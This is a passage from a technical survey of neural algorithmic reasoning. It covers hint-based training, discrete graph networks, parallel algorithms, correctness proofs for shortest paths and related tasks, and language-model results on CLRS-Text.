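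The method helps less on other problems. For spanning trees, the corresponding rule is that only the order of the edge weights matters, but using it in training changed the scores by half a point or less. Shortest paths depend on more than the order of the weights. Multiplying all the weights by the same number preserves the paths, but the network already rescales its states internally, so training on such examples adds almost nothing.

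### Hints that show what a step can ignore

The 95.16% comes from Hint-ReLIC, which Bevilacqua and colleagues based on the observation that most of the input has no effect on any one step. For example, bubble sort's first step on the list [2, 1, 3] is to compare 2 with 1 and swap them. Its first step on [2, 1, 5, 3] is the same, because the added 5 comes later in the list. On [2, 5, 1, 3], it instead compares 2 with 5 and leaves them in place.

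Hint-ReLIC turns such cases into training examples in four stages:

1. Pick a step of the algorithm at random.
2. Add elements to the input that leave this step, and all the steps before it, unchanged.
3. Run the network on both inputs.
4. Train it to represent the correct hint in the same way on both, and differently from the wrong alternatives.

Depth-first search always prefers the neighbour with the lowest label, so adding nodes with higher labels than the node it is visiting cannot change that node's parent. The network has to give the true parent the same representation in both graphs and distinguish it from every other candidate, including the added nodes. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova adapted the loss above from this earlier work, whose loss has the same general form but also penalises the network for giving different probabilities on the two graphs.

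This replaces the usual hint loss. It addresses size directly, because the two inputs can have different numbers of nodes but require the same next step. The added nodes never made an input more than one node larger than the largest training input, so the 64-node tests still required extrapolation. Someone still has to work out, for each algorithm, which additions leave the next step unchanged. In some cases Bevilacqua and colleagues settled for additions that met this condition only approximately.

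All four methods in the next table use Triplet-GMPNN. The third column of scores is for the improved network without hints, with the extra loss on the tasks where it applies.

| Task | Ordinary hints | No hints | No hints, improved | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.12 | 68.50 | 98.74 | 95.16 |
| Insertion sort | 75.28 | 77.29 | 98.74 | 92.70 |
| Binary search | 74.60 | 93.21 | 87.12 | 89.68 |
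| Strongly connected components | 38.53 | 57.63 | 66.38 | 76.79 |
| Shortest paths in acyclic graphs | 88.12 | 97.62 | 98.18 | 98.17 |
| Bellman–Ford | 96.67 | 93.26 | 95.25 | 95.54 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 46.51 | 40.80 | 42.16 | 72.23 |
| Articulation points | 88.93 | 81.97 | 94.55 | 98.45 |
| Average of 17 tasks | 78.9 | 83.2 | 91.0 | 93.0 |

The network's average score is lowest when it is trained to predict the hints and highest when it uses the same hints to learn what to ignore. Hint-ReLIC, which takes the second approach, beat plain training without hints on 15 of the 17 tasks, losing only on breadth-first search and binary search. Its lead over the improved network without hints is smaller and varies by task. That lead averages about four points on the 13 tasks other than sorting, and more than half of it comes from Floyd–Warshall.

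Hint-ReLIC also gives the network reversed pointers, so each node has information about which nodes point to it. Adding these to ordinary hints raised the average by only 1.5 points, to 80.4%. The new loss accounts for the rest of the gain. On heapsort, for example, reversed pointers raised the score from 32.12% to 49.13%, and the new loss raised it further to 95.16%.

### An insertion sort network that follows its hints

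Mylonas and Spyropoulos studied what the official CLRS baseline learns from insertion sort hints, then built a network that had to follow those hints. In the baseline, the output loss fell quickly over 1,000 training steps while the hint loss barely changed. Accuracy on a typical hint stayed low at all 15 transitions of a 16-element sort.

As described earlier, the output decoder could often produce a fully sorted list long before insertion sort would have finished. For 5 of the 64 lists, it did so after only two steps. Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this rush-to-output behaviour. It is a shortcut because the network prepares the final answer without carrying out the steps it was supposed to learn. It isn't clear from the test what method the network used instead.

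Their baseline appears less sequential than the hint-trained network of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova. However, the two experiments used lists of different lengths, and the baseline might have learned the hints better with more training, since 1,000 steps is only a tenth of a standard run. In both experiments, a network produced good answers without a close connection to its hints.

The new network, Discrete Neural Insertion Sort, removes most of the room for a shortcut. It differs from the baseline in several ways:

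- Nodes stand for positions in the list, and each can exchange messages only with the positions next to it. Values move between nodes, whereas in CLRS-30 the values stay put and the pointers change.
- Each node carries one of six states, written as four bits. The states mark the element that the algorithm is inserting, the element to its left, the end of the sorted stretch, and so on.
- The network receives the result of every comparison between neighbouring values, so it doesn't have to learn to compare numbers.
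- After every step, the network reduces each node's vector to one of the allowed states and discards everything else.

In the earlier example, 3 has to move into the sorted stretch 2, 4, 5. The network swaps it with 5, then with 4, and stops when it reaches 2. A learned gate $g_{mv}$ decides whether node $v$ should take the value of its neighbour $m$:

$$s_v' = \sum_{m} g_{mv}\,s_m + \Big(1 - \sum_{m} g_{mv}\Big)\,s_v$$

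Here $s_v$ is the value at node $v$. For a swap, the gates between the two nodes are 1 in both directions, and each node takes the other's value. When all the gates are 0, no values move. The gates can take values between 0 and 1 during training, but during testing they are exactly 0 or 1, so the network copies values without changing them.

When an insertion ends, the marker for the next element has to move on. The node involved may be far from the last comparison, so this decision needs information from elsewhere in the list. Mylonas and Spyropoulos added a virtual node that collects information from all the connections and sends a summary to every position.

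After training on lists of 16 elements, the network sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 elements and got every intermediate state right. The longer lists required far more steps than those in training, because the network moves values only one place at a time. A random list of 16 elements takes about 70 comparisons, and one of 128 takes about 4,200.

The gates explain much of this success. Each gate's decision depends on two states and one comparison, so there are at most $6 \times 6 \times 2 = 72$ combinations. A longer list repeats the same combinations, so the gates have nothing new to learn. The virtual node is, in principle, less certain to work on longer lists, because it takes a weighted average over all the connections, and their number grows with the list.

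Supervising the states and values alone was not enough. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also used a separate loss to train the virtual node to recognize when an insertion had ended. Without this loss, the network sorted none of the lists, even at 16 elements. The virtual node still had all the information it needed, but the other losses did not lead it to use that information.

Teacher forcing, which gives the network the true states and values at every training step, did no harm here. Even good continuous predictions usually differ a little from the truth, so the network receives unfamiliar inputs as soon as it runs on its own predictions. With discrete states and exact copying, a correct prediction is identical to the true hint, so the network receives the same kind of states in testing as in training, as long as it makes no mistakes.

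To get this result, Mylonas and Spyropoulos had to supply the chain, the comparisons, the six states and the signal for the end of an insertion, all of which are specific to this algorithm.

### Parallel algorithms as targets

Hints are also more useful when they come from an algorithm that suits the network. Most textbook algorithms perform one operation at a time, but a graph network updates every node at every step. Bubble sort on 64 elements makes 2,016 comparisons, one per step. The network therefore updates each of the 64 nodes 2,016 times, and nearly all of these updates must leave the node's state unchanged.

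Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, measure this waste as node efficiency,

$$\eta = \frac{C(n)}{n\,T(n)}$$

where $C(n)$ is the total number of operations in the algorithm that the network executes, and $T(n)$ is the number of steps the network takes. For bubble sort, $\eta$ is 1/64 at 64 elements. Odd–even transposition sort also makes 2,016 comparisons but does them in 64 rounds, which gives an $\eta$ of about a half. In one round it compares the first element with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, and in the next round it shifts the pairs by one place. On [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], the first round gives [2, 5, 3, 4, 1] and the second gives [2, 3, 5, 1, 4]. The list is in order after five rounds.

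They compared three sequential algorithms with parallel ones for the same problems:

- Binary search repeatedly halves a sorted list to find where a value belongs. In the parallel version, every element compares itself with the value at once, and the network picks the first that qualifies.
- Odd–even transposition sort replaces bubble sort.
- For strongly connected components, the sequential algorithm relies on depth-first search. The parallel one runs two breadth-first searches from a node, one along the edges and one against them. The nodes that both searches reach form a component.

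The sequential and parallel versions of each task both supplied hints. The networks trained for 2,000 steps on inputs of up to 16 elements. The table shows how the score on 64-element inputs, averaged over three runs, changed from the sequential version to the parallel one.

| Processor | Searching | Sorting | Strongly connected components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 79.8 → 100 | 34.5 → 52.4 | 34.0 → 75.0 |
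| Pointer graph network | 77.2 → 100 | 50.9 → 62.0 | 35.1 → 82.3 |
| Graph attention | 3.4 → 100 | 28.6 → 34.3 | 28.9 → 76.6 |
| Deep Sets | 67.2 → 100 | 57.5 → 77.8 | 26.2 → 41.1 |

With vectors of 128 numbers, the networks did better in every case when trained on the parallel algorithm, and training time fell by more than half. The evidence is strongest for searching and for finding strongly connected components. On sorting, the three networks that exchange messages had standard deviations of 20 to 26 points with the parallel algorithm, which is larger than the improvement. With vectors of eight numbers, the message-passing network did better on bubble sort than on the parallel sort.

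The parallel algorithm for strongly connected components can be as inefficient as the sequential one in the worst case, but scores more than doubled with it on three of the four processors, so efficiency alone doesn't explain the scores. Engelmayer and colleagues attribute the improvement to breadth-first search. Repeating a node's update in such a search doesn't change the result, so the network doesn't have to learn when not to update it. In a depth-first search, nodes must be updated in a particular order.

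### Conditions under which hints help

Ordinary hints seem to do the most harm when they describe a sequential algorithm for a problem that a network could solve in parallel. In the comparison with Triplet-GMPNN, they lowered scores by 36 points on heapsort, 19 on binary search, 19 on strongly connected components and 10 on shortest paths in acyclic graphs. Dijkstra's algorithm on sparse graphs is another example, since Bellman–Ford finds the same routes by updating all the nodes at once. When the reference algorithm is already parallel, hints usually do little harm and sometimes help. They raised scores by three points on Bellman–Ford, six on Floyd–Warshall and 18 on the largest eccentricity graphs. Prim's algorithm is an exception, because it is sequential but hints raised its score by two points.

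Depth-first search is different because its answer depends on the order of the visits, and there is no known easy way to compute that order in parallel. Hints help most on this task. FloydNet needed them for its perfect score, and Mohsenvand's network, which trained without hints, did no better than FloydNet without them. On most CLRS-30 tasks, though, *FloydNet* reports that removing hints improved results, and the networks without hints also did better at sizes up to 256. Depth may explain some of the difference, since the networks with hints had only eight layers and the others had 32 to 80.

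Hints also help more when the network cannot avoid using them. An ordinary network can store any information in its hidden state and ignore the hints. ForgetNet's large gain on depth-first search fits this explanation, because removing the hidden state left the predicted hints as the only record of progress. Restricting a network to discrete states that it learns from hints has a similar effect. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* applies a milder constraint, using reconstruction to train the encoder to preserve the hints it receives.

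Supervising the intermediate steps works only if the hints contain everything the next step depends on, as the failure without the end-of-insertion signal shows. Training must also prepare the network for the hints it will receive when it runs alone. Even then, a network can reproduce every hint on the small training inputs and still fail outside the training range, as some did in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*.

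## Can a network be made correct at every size?

Networks can be made correct at every size for some algorithms. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks on graphs of at most 16 nodes, then checked a finite list of cases to show that the networks carry out six graph algorithms correctly on graphs of any size. Their method needs hints and leaves arithmetic to ordinary code. Several theorems give similar results for other designs, but most hold only for a fixed number of steps or don't guarantee that training will succeed.

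### A network with finitely many states

Most neural algorithmic reasoners carry vectors of real numbers from step to step, and on larger inputs these can drift to values that training never covered. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova prevent this with three constraints:

- Every node and edge is always in one of a fixed number of states, such as "reached" and "not reached". After each step, the network picks the highest-scoring state and discards everything else in the vector.
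- Each node receives exactly one message, from a neighbour or from itself. The network computes attention scores as usual but puts all the weight on the highest one.
- Numbers such as edge weights and node labels stay outside the states. They affect the attention only by breaking ties between neighbours whose states are equally important.

Breadth-first search needs only two node states. Suppose node 7 is unreached, its neighbour 2 is also unreached, and its neighbours 3 and 5 are reached. One step can go as follows:

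1. Node 7 scores its neighbours by their states. Reached neighbours score higher, so 3 and 5 tie for first place.
2. The labels break the tie in favour of 3, the lower number.
3. Node 7 receives a single message, which tells it that the sender is reached.
4. Node 7 becomes reached, and its edge to node 3 becomes its parent pointer.

An unreached node with no reached neighbours receives an "unreached" message and stays unreached. A node that is already reached can attend to itself, so it stays reached. The step works the same way whether a node has three neighbours or 3,000.

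Shortest paths also require addition. Let $s_i$ be the number stored at node $i$ and $s_{ij}$ the number on the edge from $i$ to $j$. If $x_i$ and $e_{ij}$ are their states, the numbers change by the rules

$$s_{ij}' = \mathrm{inc}(e_{ij}) + \mathrm{keep}(e_{ij})\,s_{ij} + \mathrm{push}(x_i)\,s_i$$

$$s_i' = \mathrm{inc}(x_i) + \mathrm{keep}(x_i)\,s_i + \sum_j \mathrm{push}(e_{ji})\,s_{ji}$$

where inc, keep and push are learned functions that output only 0 or 1. If a node is at distance 3 from the source and one of its edges has weight 2, setting keep and push to 1 puts $2 + 3 = 5$ on the edge. At the next step, the node at the other end can take the 5 as its own distance. The network learns when to add, and ordinary arithmetic does the adding, so a distance of 500 is no harder than a distance of 5.

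Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the discrete networks on SALSA-CLRS graphs for 1,000 steps, with hints and teacher forcing. On all six tasks, the networks reached 100% graph accuracy at 16, 80, 160, 800 and 1,600 nodes, over five seeds. The pointer graph network did not completely solve any 1,600-node graph on four of the six tasks. A single discrete network trained on all six tasks also scored 100%. Without the step that reduces vectors to states, the network did no better than the baselines.

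Teacher forcing did no harm, just as in the discrete insertion sort network that Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted from this design. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* notes that with teacher forcing, an error at one step never changes the weights through earlier steps.

### Checking every case

A node can be in only a small number of situations. Its next state depends only on its current state and one message, and the message depends only on the states of the sender and the edge. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could therefore list all the combinations and check that each one leads to the state the algorithm requires. This check proves that the networks are correct at every size, which the perfect scores alone would not do.

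They also had to check that the attention uses numbers to break ties as intended. The network marks the edge with the best number, and this mark has to raise the edge's score for every pair of states. Their trained networks passed both checks. If the starting states and every possible step are right, the states are right after any number of steps, on a graph of any size or type.

This is much stronger evidence than a perfect test score, but it depends on exact arithmetic and on someone supplying the number of steps, which came from the reference algorithm in these experiments. The argument doesn't guarantee that training will find a correct network, but the checks would reveal an incorrect one.

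### An earlier design built from learned subroutines

*Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) had already separated choosing which numbers to look at from computing with them. Its engine is a transformer that reads a list of 8-bit binary numbers and a mask that hides some of them. The transformer outputs a value and a pointer to an element, and a small convolutional network uses the pointer to update the mask.

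To sort [5, 2, 4, 3, 1], the engine finds the smallest visible number, 1, and hides it. It then finds and hides 2, and continues until no numbers are left. Yan and colleagues reused the same trained engine in Dijkstra's algorithm, where it picks the nearest unvisited node and the shorter of two routes. They trained a second engine to add, and connected the two by following the textbook algorithm.

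Yan and colleagues trained neural execution engines on inputs of at most eight elements. The engines were 100% accurate on selection sort, merge sort, shortest paths and spanning trees at sizes 25, 50, 75 and 100. The only reported errors were on shortest paths, where accuracy was 99.99% at 92 nodes and 99.98% at 97 nodes. An ordinary transformer trained on the intermediate steps of selection sort fell below 10% accuracy at 100 elements.

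No one has proved that the engines work at every size, and there are two reasons to doubt that they do. First, they use 8-bit numbers, which can't represent a distance above 255. Second, they use softmax attention, so in selection sort the attention weights must spread out when the list is long enough. Merge sort avoids the second problem because the mask leaves only two numbers visible at each comparison, however long the lists are.

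### Exact execution with less supervision

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried to train discrete networks without hints, but only on breadth-first search. They varied the number of states, the training sizes and the training schedule, but no network reached a perfect validation score. The best ones used their $k$ states to label nodes by distance from the source, which works only up to distance $k$. According to Mohsenvand, this approach got 79% of nodes right on 64-node graphs.

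A network with only two node states and two edge states has too few states to store such labels. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that for networks this small, a perfect score on sufficiently varied validation graphs would imply correctness at every size. However, such networks are difficult to train.

Mohsenvand later had more success with final answers alone. The network described earlier keeps some real numbers in its state, but a stricter version passes on only the yes/no results of comparisons between counts. It rebuilds its state at every step from these results and the input, so no real-valued state can drift between steps. On depth-first search, where the less strict version scored 72.97%, the stricter version was right on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes.

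The strict version also succeeded at finding the largest item in a set, the task on which the softmax attention head of Veličković and colleagues had failed at large sizes. Mohsenvand trained ten copies with different seeds on sets of no more than 16 items, and none fell below 99.95% accuracy at any size tested, the largest being 16,384 items. When Mohsenvand trained the same network with a soft count instead of an exact one, accuracy fell to 42% at 4,096 items. Switching to exact counts after training, without changing the weights, raised it to at least 99.96%, which shows that the network had learned the right comparisons and that the soft count had caused the errors.

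These scores don't prove that a network is correct, but Mohsenvand did prove it for another task, working out who is an ancestor of whom from a list of family statements. A finite check on the weights proved that all 23 networks that had learned the task were correct for any number of statements, as long as the statements contain no cycles and the network receives them correctly.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained a network with an intermediate amount of supervision. The network controls a marker on an unlimited grid. At each step it reads one symbol, writes one and moves, like a person doing long addition on squared paper. The network is trained on what an expert program reads, writes and does at each step, but not on the program's internal states.

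The network learned to add 5,000-digit binary numbers, the largest size tested, from 25 examples with at most three digits. After training on 250 examples of decimal addition, it added two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines, which requires about 50 million correct actions in a row. Some training schedules worked less well.

Papazov and colleagues moved from test results to a proof by grouping the network's hidden vectors into clusters and treating each cluster as one state of a finite machine. They proved that the machines extracted for addition, multiplication and simulating any Turing machine follow the expert program on inputs of every length. The proof covers the network itself only if its hidden vectors stay close to these clusters on all inputs, and the researchers could test this on only some inputs.

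They also showed why a proof is necessary. They constructed a machine that reproduces every training example of binary addition and is correct on all inputs of up to three digits, but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 states, compared with 11 for the correct machine. Training mostly did not produce such machines, even in networks large enough to represent them, and Papazov and colleagues do not fully know why. They also proved that no general procedure can take any two such machines and compute a length such that, if the machines agree on all inputs up to that length, they will agree on all longer ones.

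### A theorem for Bellman–Ford

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved a different kind of guarantee in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*. If a network learns a fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps and combines messages by taking the minimum, then fitting certain small graphs well enough ensures that it is also right on larger ones.

Their simplest example has five parameters. With $\sigma(x) = \max(0, x)$, it computes

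$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(c \,\min_{u}\, \sigma(a_1 h_u + a_2 w_{uv} + b_1) + b_2\Big)$$

where $h_u$ is the current distance of node $u$ and $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge to $v$. This is exactly one step of Bellman–Ford if $c\,a_1 = c\,a_2 = 1$ and $c\,b_1 + b_2 = 0$. For instance, the inner layer can double every distance if the outer layer halves it again.

Nerem and colleagues showed that eight training graphs, each a path of one or two edges, are enough to force these values. Each $\sigma$ either passes on its input or outputs zero, so on any one path the network computes one of four linear functions. The eight paths rule out the wrong functions and determine the products of the weights. If the error on every training node is below $\varepsilon/20$, the network's output for any node in any graph is between $(1-\varepsilon)d - \varepsilon$ and $(1+\varepsilon)d + \varepsilon$, where $d$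 is the node's correct one-step distance.

Their main theorem covers larger networks that learn $K$ steps. A larger network has many more ways to fit the training paths, so the loss also charges a price $\eta$ for every nonzero parameter:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average error} + \eta \times \text{number of nonzero parameters}$$

The proof has four stages:

1. A network with $L$ rounds of messages, whose learned functions have $m$ layers each, can carry out $K$ steps exactly with $mL + mK + K$ nonzero parameters. If all three values are 2, that makes ten parameters.
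2. Some of the training graphs are impossible to fit with fewer. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to networks with exactly this number.
3. With so few nonzero parameters, the network reduces to a chain of simple updates in which each node holds one number, takes a minimum over its neighbours and rescales the result.
4. Training paths with different edge weights force the scaling factors close to the values that Bellman–Ford needs.

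Let $M$ be the number of nodes reachable from the source in the training graphs. If the loss is within a small enough $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the network predicts every $K$-step distance on every graph with a relative error of at most $M\varepsilon$. With $M = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the error is at most 0.5%.

Gradient descent can't directly minimise a count of nonzero parameters, so in the experiments Nerem and colleagues penalised the sum of the parameters' absolute values. They trained a network on two steps and measured its average relative error on sparse random graphs. They then applied the same network three times to cover six steps.

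| Nodes | Two steps, no penalty | Two steps, penalty | Six steps, no penalty | Six steps, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.36% | 6.2% | 0.22% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.36% | 8.8% | 0.29% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.35% | 9.5% | 0.41% |

Size barely affected the error on two steps even without the penalty, but the penalty mattered more when the network ran repeatedly. Nerem and colleagues also report that the trained network's loss was low enough for the theorem to apply. *MINAR* trained a network of this kind on graphs of up to six nodes, tested it on graphs of up to 200, and identified the parameters that carry out Bellman–Ford.

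The theorem applies to graphs of any size, but only to routes of limited length, because $K$ is fixed. Applying the network repeatedly lets it handle longer routes, but errors can then compound. In the worst case, an error of 0.35% per application could grow to about 7% after 20 applications, or 40 steps. Small errors in distance can also produce wrong pointers when two routes are almost equally long.

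### Which other algorithms have such a guarantee?

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues generalise the idea to other algorithms. They define a distance between inputs and require a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how fast the correct answer and the network's output can each change with that distance. They also require a finite training set such that every possible input, however large, is within some distance $r$ of a training input.

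A huge graph can be close to a small one when the network combines messages by taking their minimum, because a minimum depends on which values are present, not how often they occur. If a node receives 1,000 messages with values between 0 and 1, some set of at most ten values matches them to within 0.05. A small graph can therefore stand in for the surroundings of a node with 1,000 neighbours.

Let $f$ be the network, $f^*$ the correct answer, $x$ any input and $x_i$ the nearest training input. Then

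$$|f(x) - f^*(x)| \le |f(x) - f(x_i)| + |f(x_i) - f^*(x_i)| + |f^*(x_i) - f^*(x)|$$

The middle term is the training error. The other two are at most $r$ times the Lipschitz constant of the network and of the correct answer, respectively. If both constants are 2, $r$ is 0.01 and the training error is 0.01, the error on any input is at most $0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05$. An extra loss term keeps the network's constant low during training.

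Wittig and colleagues proved that the conditions can hold for networks that combine messages by a minimum, maximum, mean or suitably scaled sum. The algorithms covered include:

- A fixed number of Bellman–Ford steps, provided the input marks the source.
- PageRank, which scores web pages by the links between them. Its error after $K$ rounds is at most $\xi^K$ for a damping factor $\xi$, whatever the size of the graph. With $\xi = 0.85$, 29 rounds bring the error below 0.01.
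- The knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. It becomes a shortest-path problem on a larger graph, and the guarantee holds for any weight limit if the number of items is bounded.

Plain sums don't meet the conditions if nodes can have any number of neighbours. A sum can count neighbours, and the counts (1, 2, 3 and so on) never get close together, so no finite training set comes near all of them. Standard message passing can't do some other tasks at all. For example, it can't find the total weight of a minimum spanning tree without a way to mark individual nodes.

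For Bellman–Ford, Wittig and colleagues need only $K+1$ training paths and use a penalty that gradient descent can minimise directly. But the edge weights and the penalty strength grow exponentially with $K$, so the method is impractical for many steps. Their experiments used two and three steps. On the most varied test graphs, the error was 0.0032 at 64 nodes and 0.0033 at 1,024. For most other algorithms, the theory shows that a suitable training set exists but doesn't give a practical way to build it.

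### Which CLRS tasks and training runs qualify?

Bellman–Ford fits the theorems best, and breadth-first search distances are the special case in which every edge has weight 1. In CLRS-30's dense graphs, the best routes use few edges, so a modest $K$ would cover them, but large Delaunay graphs would need a much larger $K$. Finding the longest common subsequence can also be written as a path problem, but the number of steps grows with the length of the strings. Matrix chain order and the optimal binary search tree combine the answers to two smaller problems at each step, so they do not reduce to a single path in the same way.

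Standard CLRS-30 training runs don't meet the theorems' assumptions even on Bellman–Ford. They use random graphs instead of the prescribed paths, omit the required penalty, and train the network to predict pointers as well as distances. The theorems therefore don't explain FloydNet's perfect score on that task.

Four of the six tasks in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* come from the CLRS-30 benchmark: breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra and Prim. A later discrete network by Mylonas and Spyropoulos adds a fifth CLRS-30 task, insertion sort. Many of the benchmark's other tasks would need additions to the design, because a node that receives a single message can't average over its neighbours in one step, and the design restricts how numbers can interact.

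### Will training reach the right solution?

Neither Nerem and colleagues nor Wittig and colleagues prove that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) include training in their proof. They train many small networks on an algorithm's individual instructions, written as bits. At each step, every node averages the networks' outputs and rounds the result back to bits before sending messages.

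They proved that this can execute breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman–Ford exactly, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and a limit on each node's number of neighbours. These three algorithms also need a distinct label for every node, so $l$-bit labels limit the graph to $2^l - 1$ nodes, or about 4.3 billion with 32 bits.

The method takes so much computation that Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues could run only message flooding, in which nodes pass a message on until all have it. Even for this task, the theory can require thousands of networks when nodes have fewer than ten neighbours. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) had used the same approach with ordinary feed-forward networks, which need the whole input in one fixed-length vector.

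*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer learns a working method for depth-first search when trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The result requires a carefully balanced set of training examples that show the search step by step.

### Has the designer already supplied the algorithm?

An obvious objection to these results is that the designers put much of the algorithm into the network. Nerem and colleagues built the minimum operation into their network, as Xu and colleagues' work on extrapolation recommends, and chose training paths that determine everything else. The training examples of Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues are the algorithm's own instructions. In the discrete networks of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, ordinary code does the addition and the hints supply the states. The network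 has to learn only a small table of transitions, which the designers already had to know to produce the hints. They could instead have written a program, which would have been faster and correct from the start.

The objection is right that these perfect scores are evidence that a network can represent an algorithm exactly, but not that it can discover one. The objection applies less to Mohsenvand's results, because that network learned from answers alone. But the network's design still favours problems that involve relations between pairs, and the same strict version can't learn to solve parity equations, which require a different kind of reasoning.

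Researchers usually reply that the trained network is meant to be one part of a larger system. Wittig and colleagues intend theirs for systems that learn from data as a whole, where training has to pass error signals through every part. They don't propose to replace classical algorithms where these already work. Nerem and colleagues suggest using their network as a shortest-path component in systems that make more complex decisions. Veličković and Blundell also originally aimed to use trained networks as parts of larger systems.

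Exactness makes that plan harder to carry out. A network that picks a single state or neighbour gives the same output after a tiny change to its input, so ordinary gradients through that choice are zero. Training then needs an approximate gradient or a softer version of the network, and the softer version loses the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the execution of the algorithm, not the layers that turn raw data into its inputs. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova point to several systems that apply neural algorithmic reasoners to real problems, but note that no established benchmark compares them.

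In one of the better tests of the idea, Mohsenvand uses approximate gradients to train an exact network alongside a fixed language model of 7 billion parameters. The language model reads statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the exact network chains them together. After training on at most 16 statements, the combination answered every ancestor question correctly with 1,000 statements, on all six seeds. The language model alone fell to 44% accuracy.

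On CLUTRR, a benchmark of family stories written by people, the combination raised accuracy from 33.3% to 64.6%. When Mohsenvand gave the exact network the family relations instead of the text, it answered correctly on every story with five to ten relations and got only nine shorter ones wrong. Almost all the errors on the written stories therefore came from reading the text, which the proofs of correctness do not cover.

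## What follows for training on easy problems and trusting answers to hard ones?

Results from neural algorithmic reasoners give little reason to trust a model's answers to hard problems just because it does well on easy ones. This matters when people want answers they can't check and can only train and test a model on easier problems with known answers. Neural algorithmic reasoners are a good test of this approach because small and large inputs stand in for easy and hard problems, and a computer can calculate the correct answers to both.

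The inference from easy to hard needs four things to be true:

- One rule gives the right answers to both easy and hard problems.
- The easy examples rule out the other rules that the model might learn instead.
- Hard problems don't contain values outside the model's training range.
- Each step stays accurate when the model repeats it more often than in training.

Algorithms meet the single-rule condition by definition, but networks trained to execute them often fail the other three conditions. The network that failed the bridges test was trained on random graphs that almost never contain the hard cases. In the shortest-path network that Mirjanić and colleagues examined, every predicted distance above 1.5 was wrong. Some networks in the 2026 study of breadth-first search reproduced every step on their training graphs but made errors on deeper ones.

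The inference from easy problems to hard ones holds for a few networks, such as the discrete ones of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova. Confidence in these networks comes from comparing every possible step with the correct one, which requires already knowing the rule. Someone who has only a list of solved easy problems can't make that comparison.

### Language models on the same algorithms

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* presents the 30 CLRS-30 tasks as text. For insertion sort, the model reads the list, writes it out after each insertion, and ends with the sorted list. The main experiment trained one model, Gemma 2B, on all 30 tasks, with 10,000 examples per task at each training size. The largest training size was 31 for 13 tasks, 10 for eight others, and 5 for the bridges task.

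These limits come partly from the length of the text. Writing out the list after every comparison in a bubble sort of 64 elements would take about 129,000 numbers, but Gemma 2B's context window holds about 8,000 tokens. The tests went up to 64 elements where the text fit.

Accuracy fell soon after inputs exceeded the largest training size. Randomising the position numbers that the model attaches to its tokens helped, but the benefit faded quickly on longer inputs. The paper concludes that language models "barely extrapolate at all" on these tasks, whereas graph networks easily handle inputs four times as large as those they trained on. It suggests that the language models do worse because they write one token at a time, while a graph network can predict many parts of an answer at once.

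The contrast is probably overstated. CLRS-Text counts an answer as right only if the whole final list matches, which is much stricter than CLRS-30's credit for each correct pointer. The graph networks in the comparison also averaged only about 75% at 64 nodes.

Bounsi and colleagues combined the two kinds of network in *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2024). They first trained a graph network on the algorithms, then let a language model use the graph network's node states while reading the same problem as text. The hybrid did better on CLRS-Text than the language model alone, including on input sizes not seen in training. But it needs each problem as a graph as well as text, so a problem stated only in words must first be converted.

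In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the transformer itself. Their task is a network of small calculations in which some variables have given values and the others depend on them. Each result is the remainder after division by 23. If $x_7 = 20$ and $x_{42} = 2$, then $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42} = 22$. If $x_{91} = 8$, then $x_{23} \times x_{91} = 176$, so $x_{101}$ is the remainder, 15. An answer counts as right only if every variable is right.

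Altabaa and colleagues trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on up to 128. A transformer that wrote out each calculation in turn was nearly perfect at the training sizes and still worked at about 40 variables, but then its accuracy collapsed. They made four changes:

1. The same transformer block runs repeatedly, for a number of rounds proportional to the depth of the problem.
2. Training supplies the correct value of each variable from the round in which the model could first compute it.
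3. After every round, the model reduces each token's state to a few discrete choices, such as which variable it is and which of the 23 values it has.
4. During training, some of the stored values are deliberately wrong, so the model learns to repair mistakes.

With the first two changes, the model did better than the one that wrote out its work, but its accuracy still declined slowly as problems grew. Discrete states removed much of that decline, and with error correction the model was nearly perfect at every size tested. This closely matches the results for graph networks, where discrete states and supervised steps also prevented drift. The model also has the same limits, since the training data must include all the intermediate values and someone must supply the depth of each problem. There are only $23 \times 23 \times 3 = 1{,}587$ combinations of two values and one of three operations,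 so a larger problem mostly repeats cases that the model has already learned.

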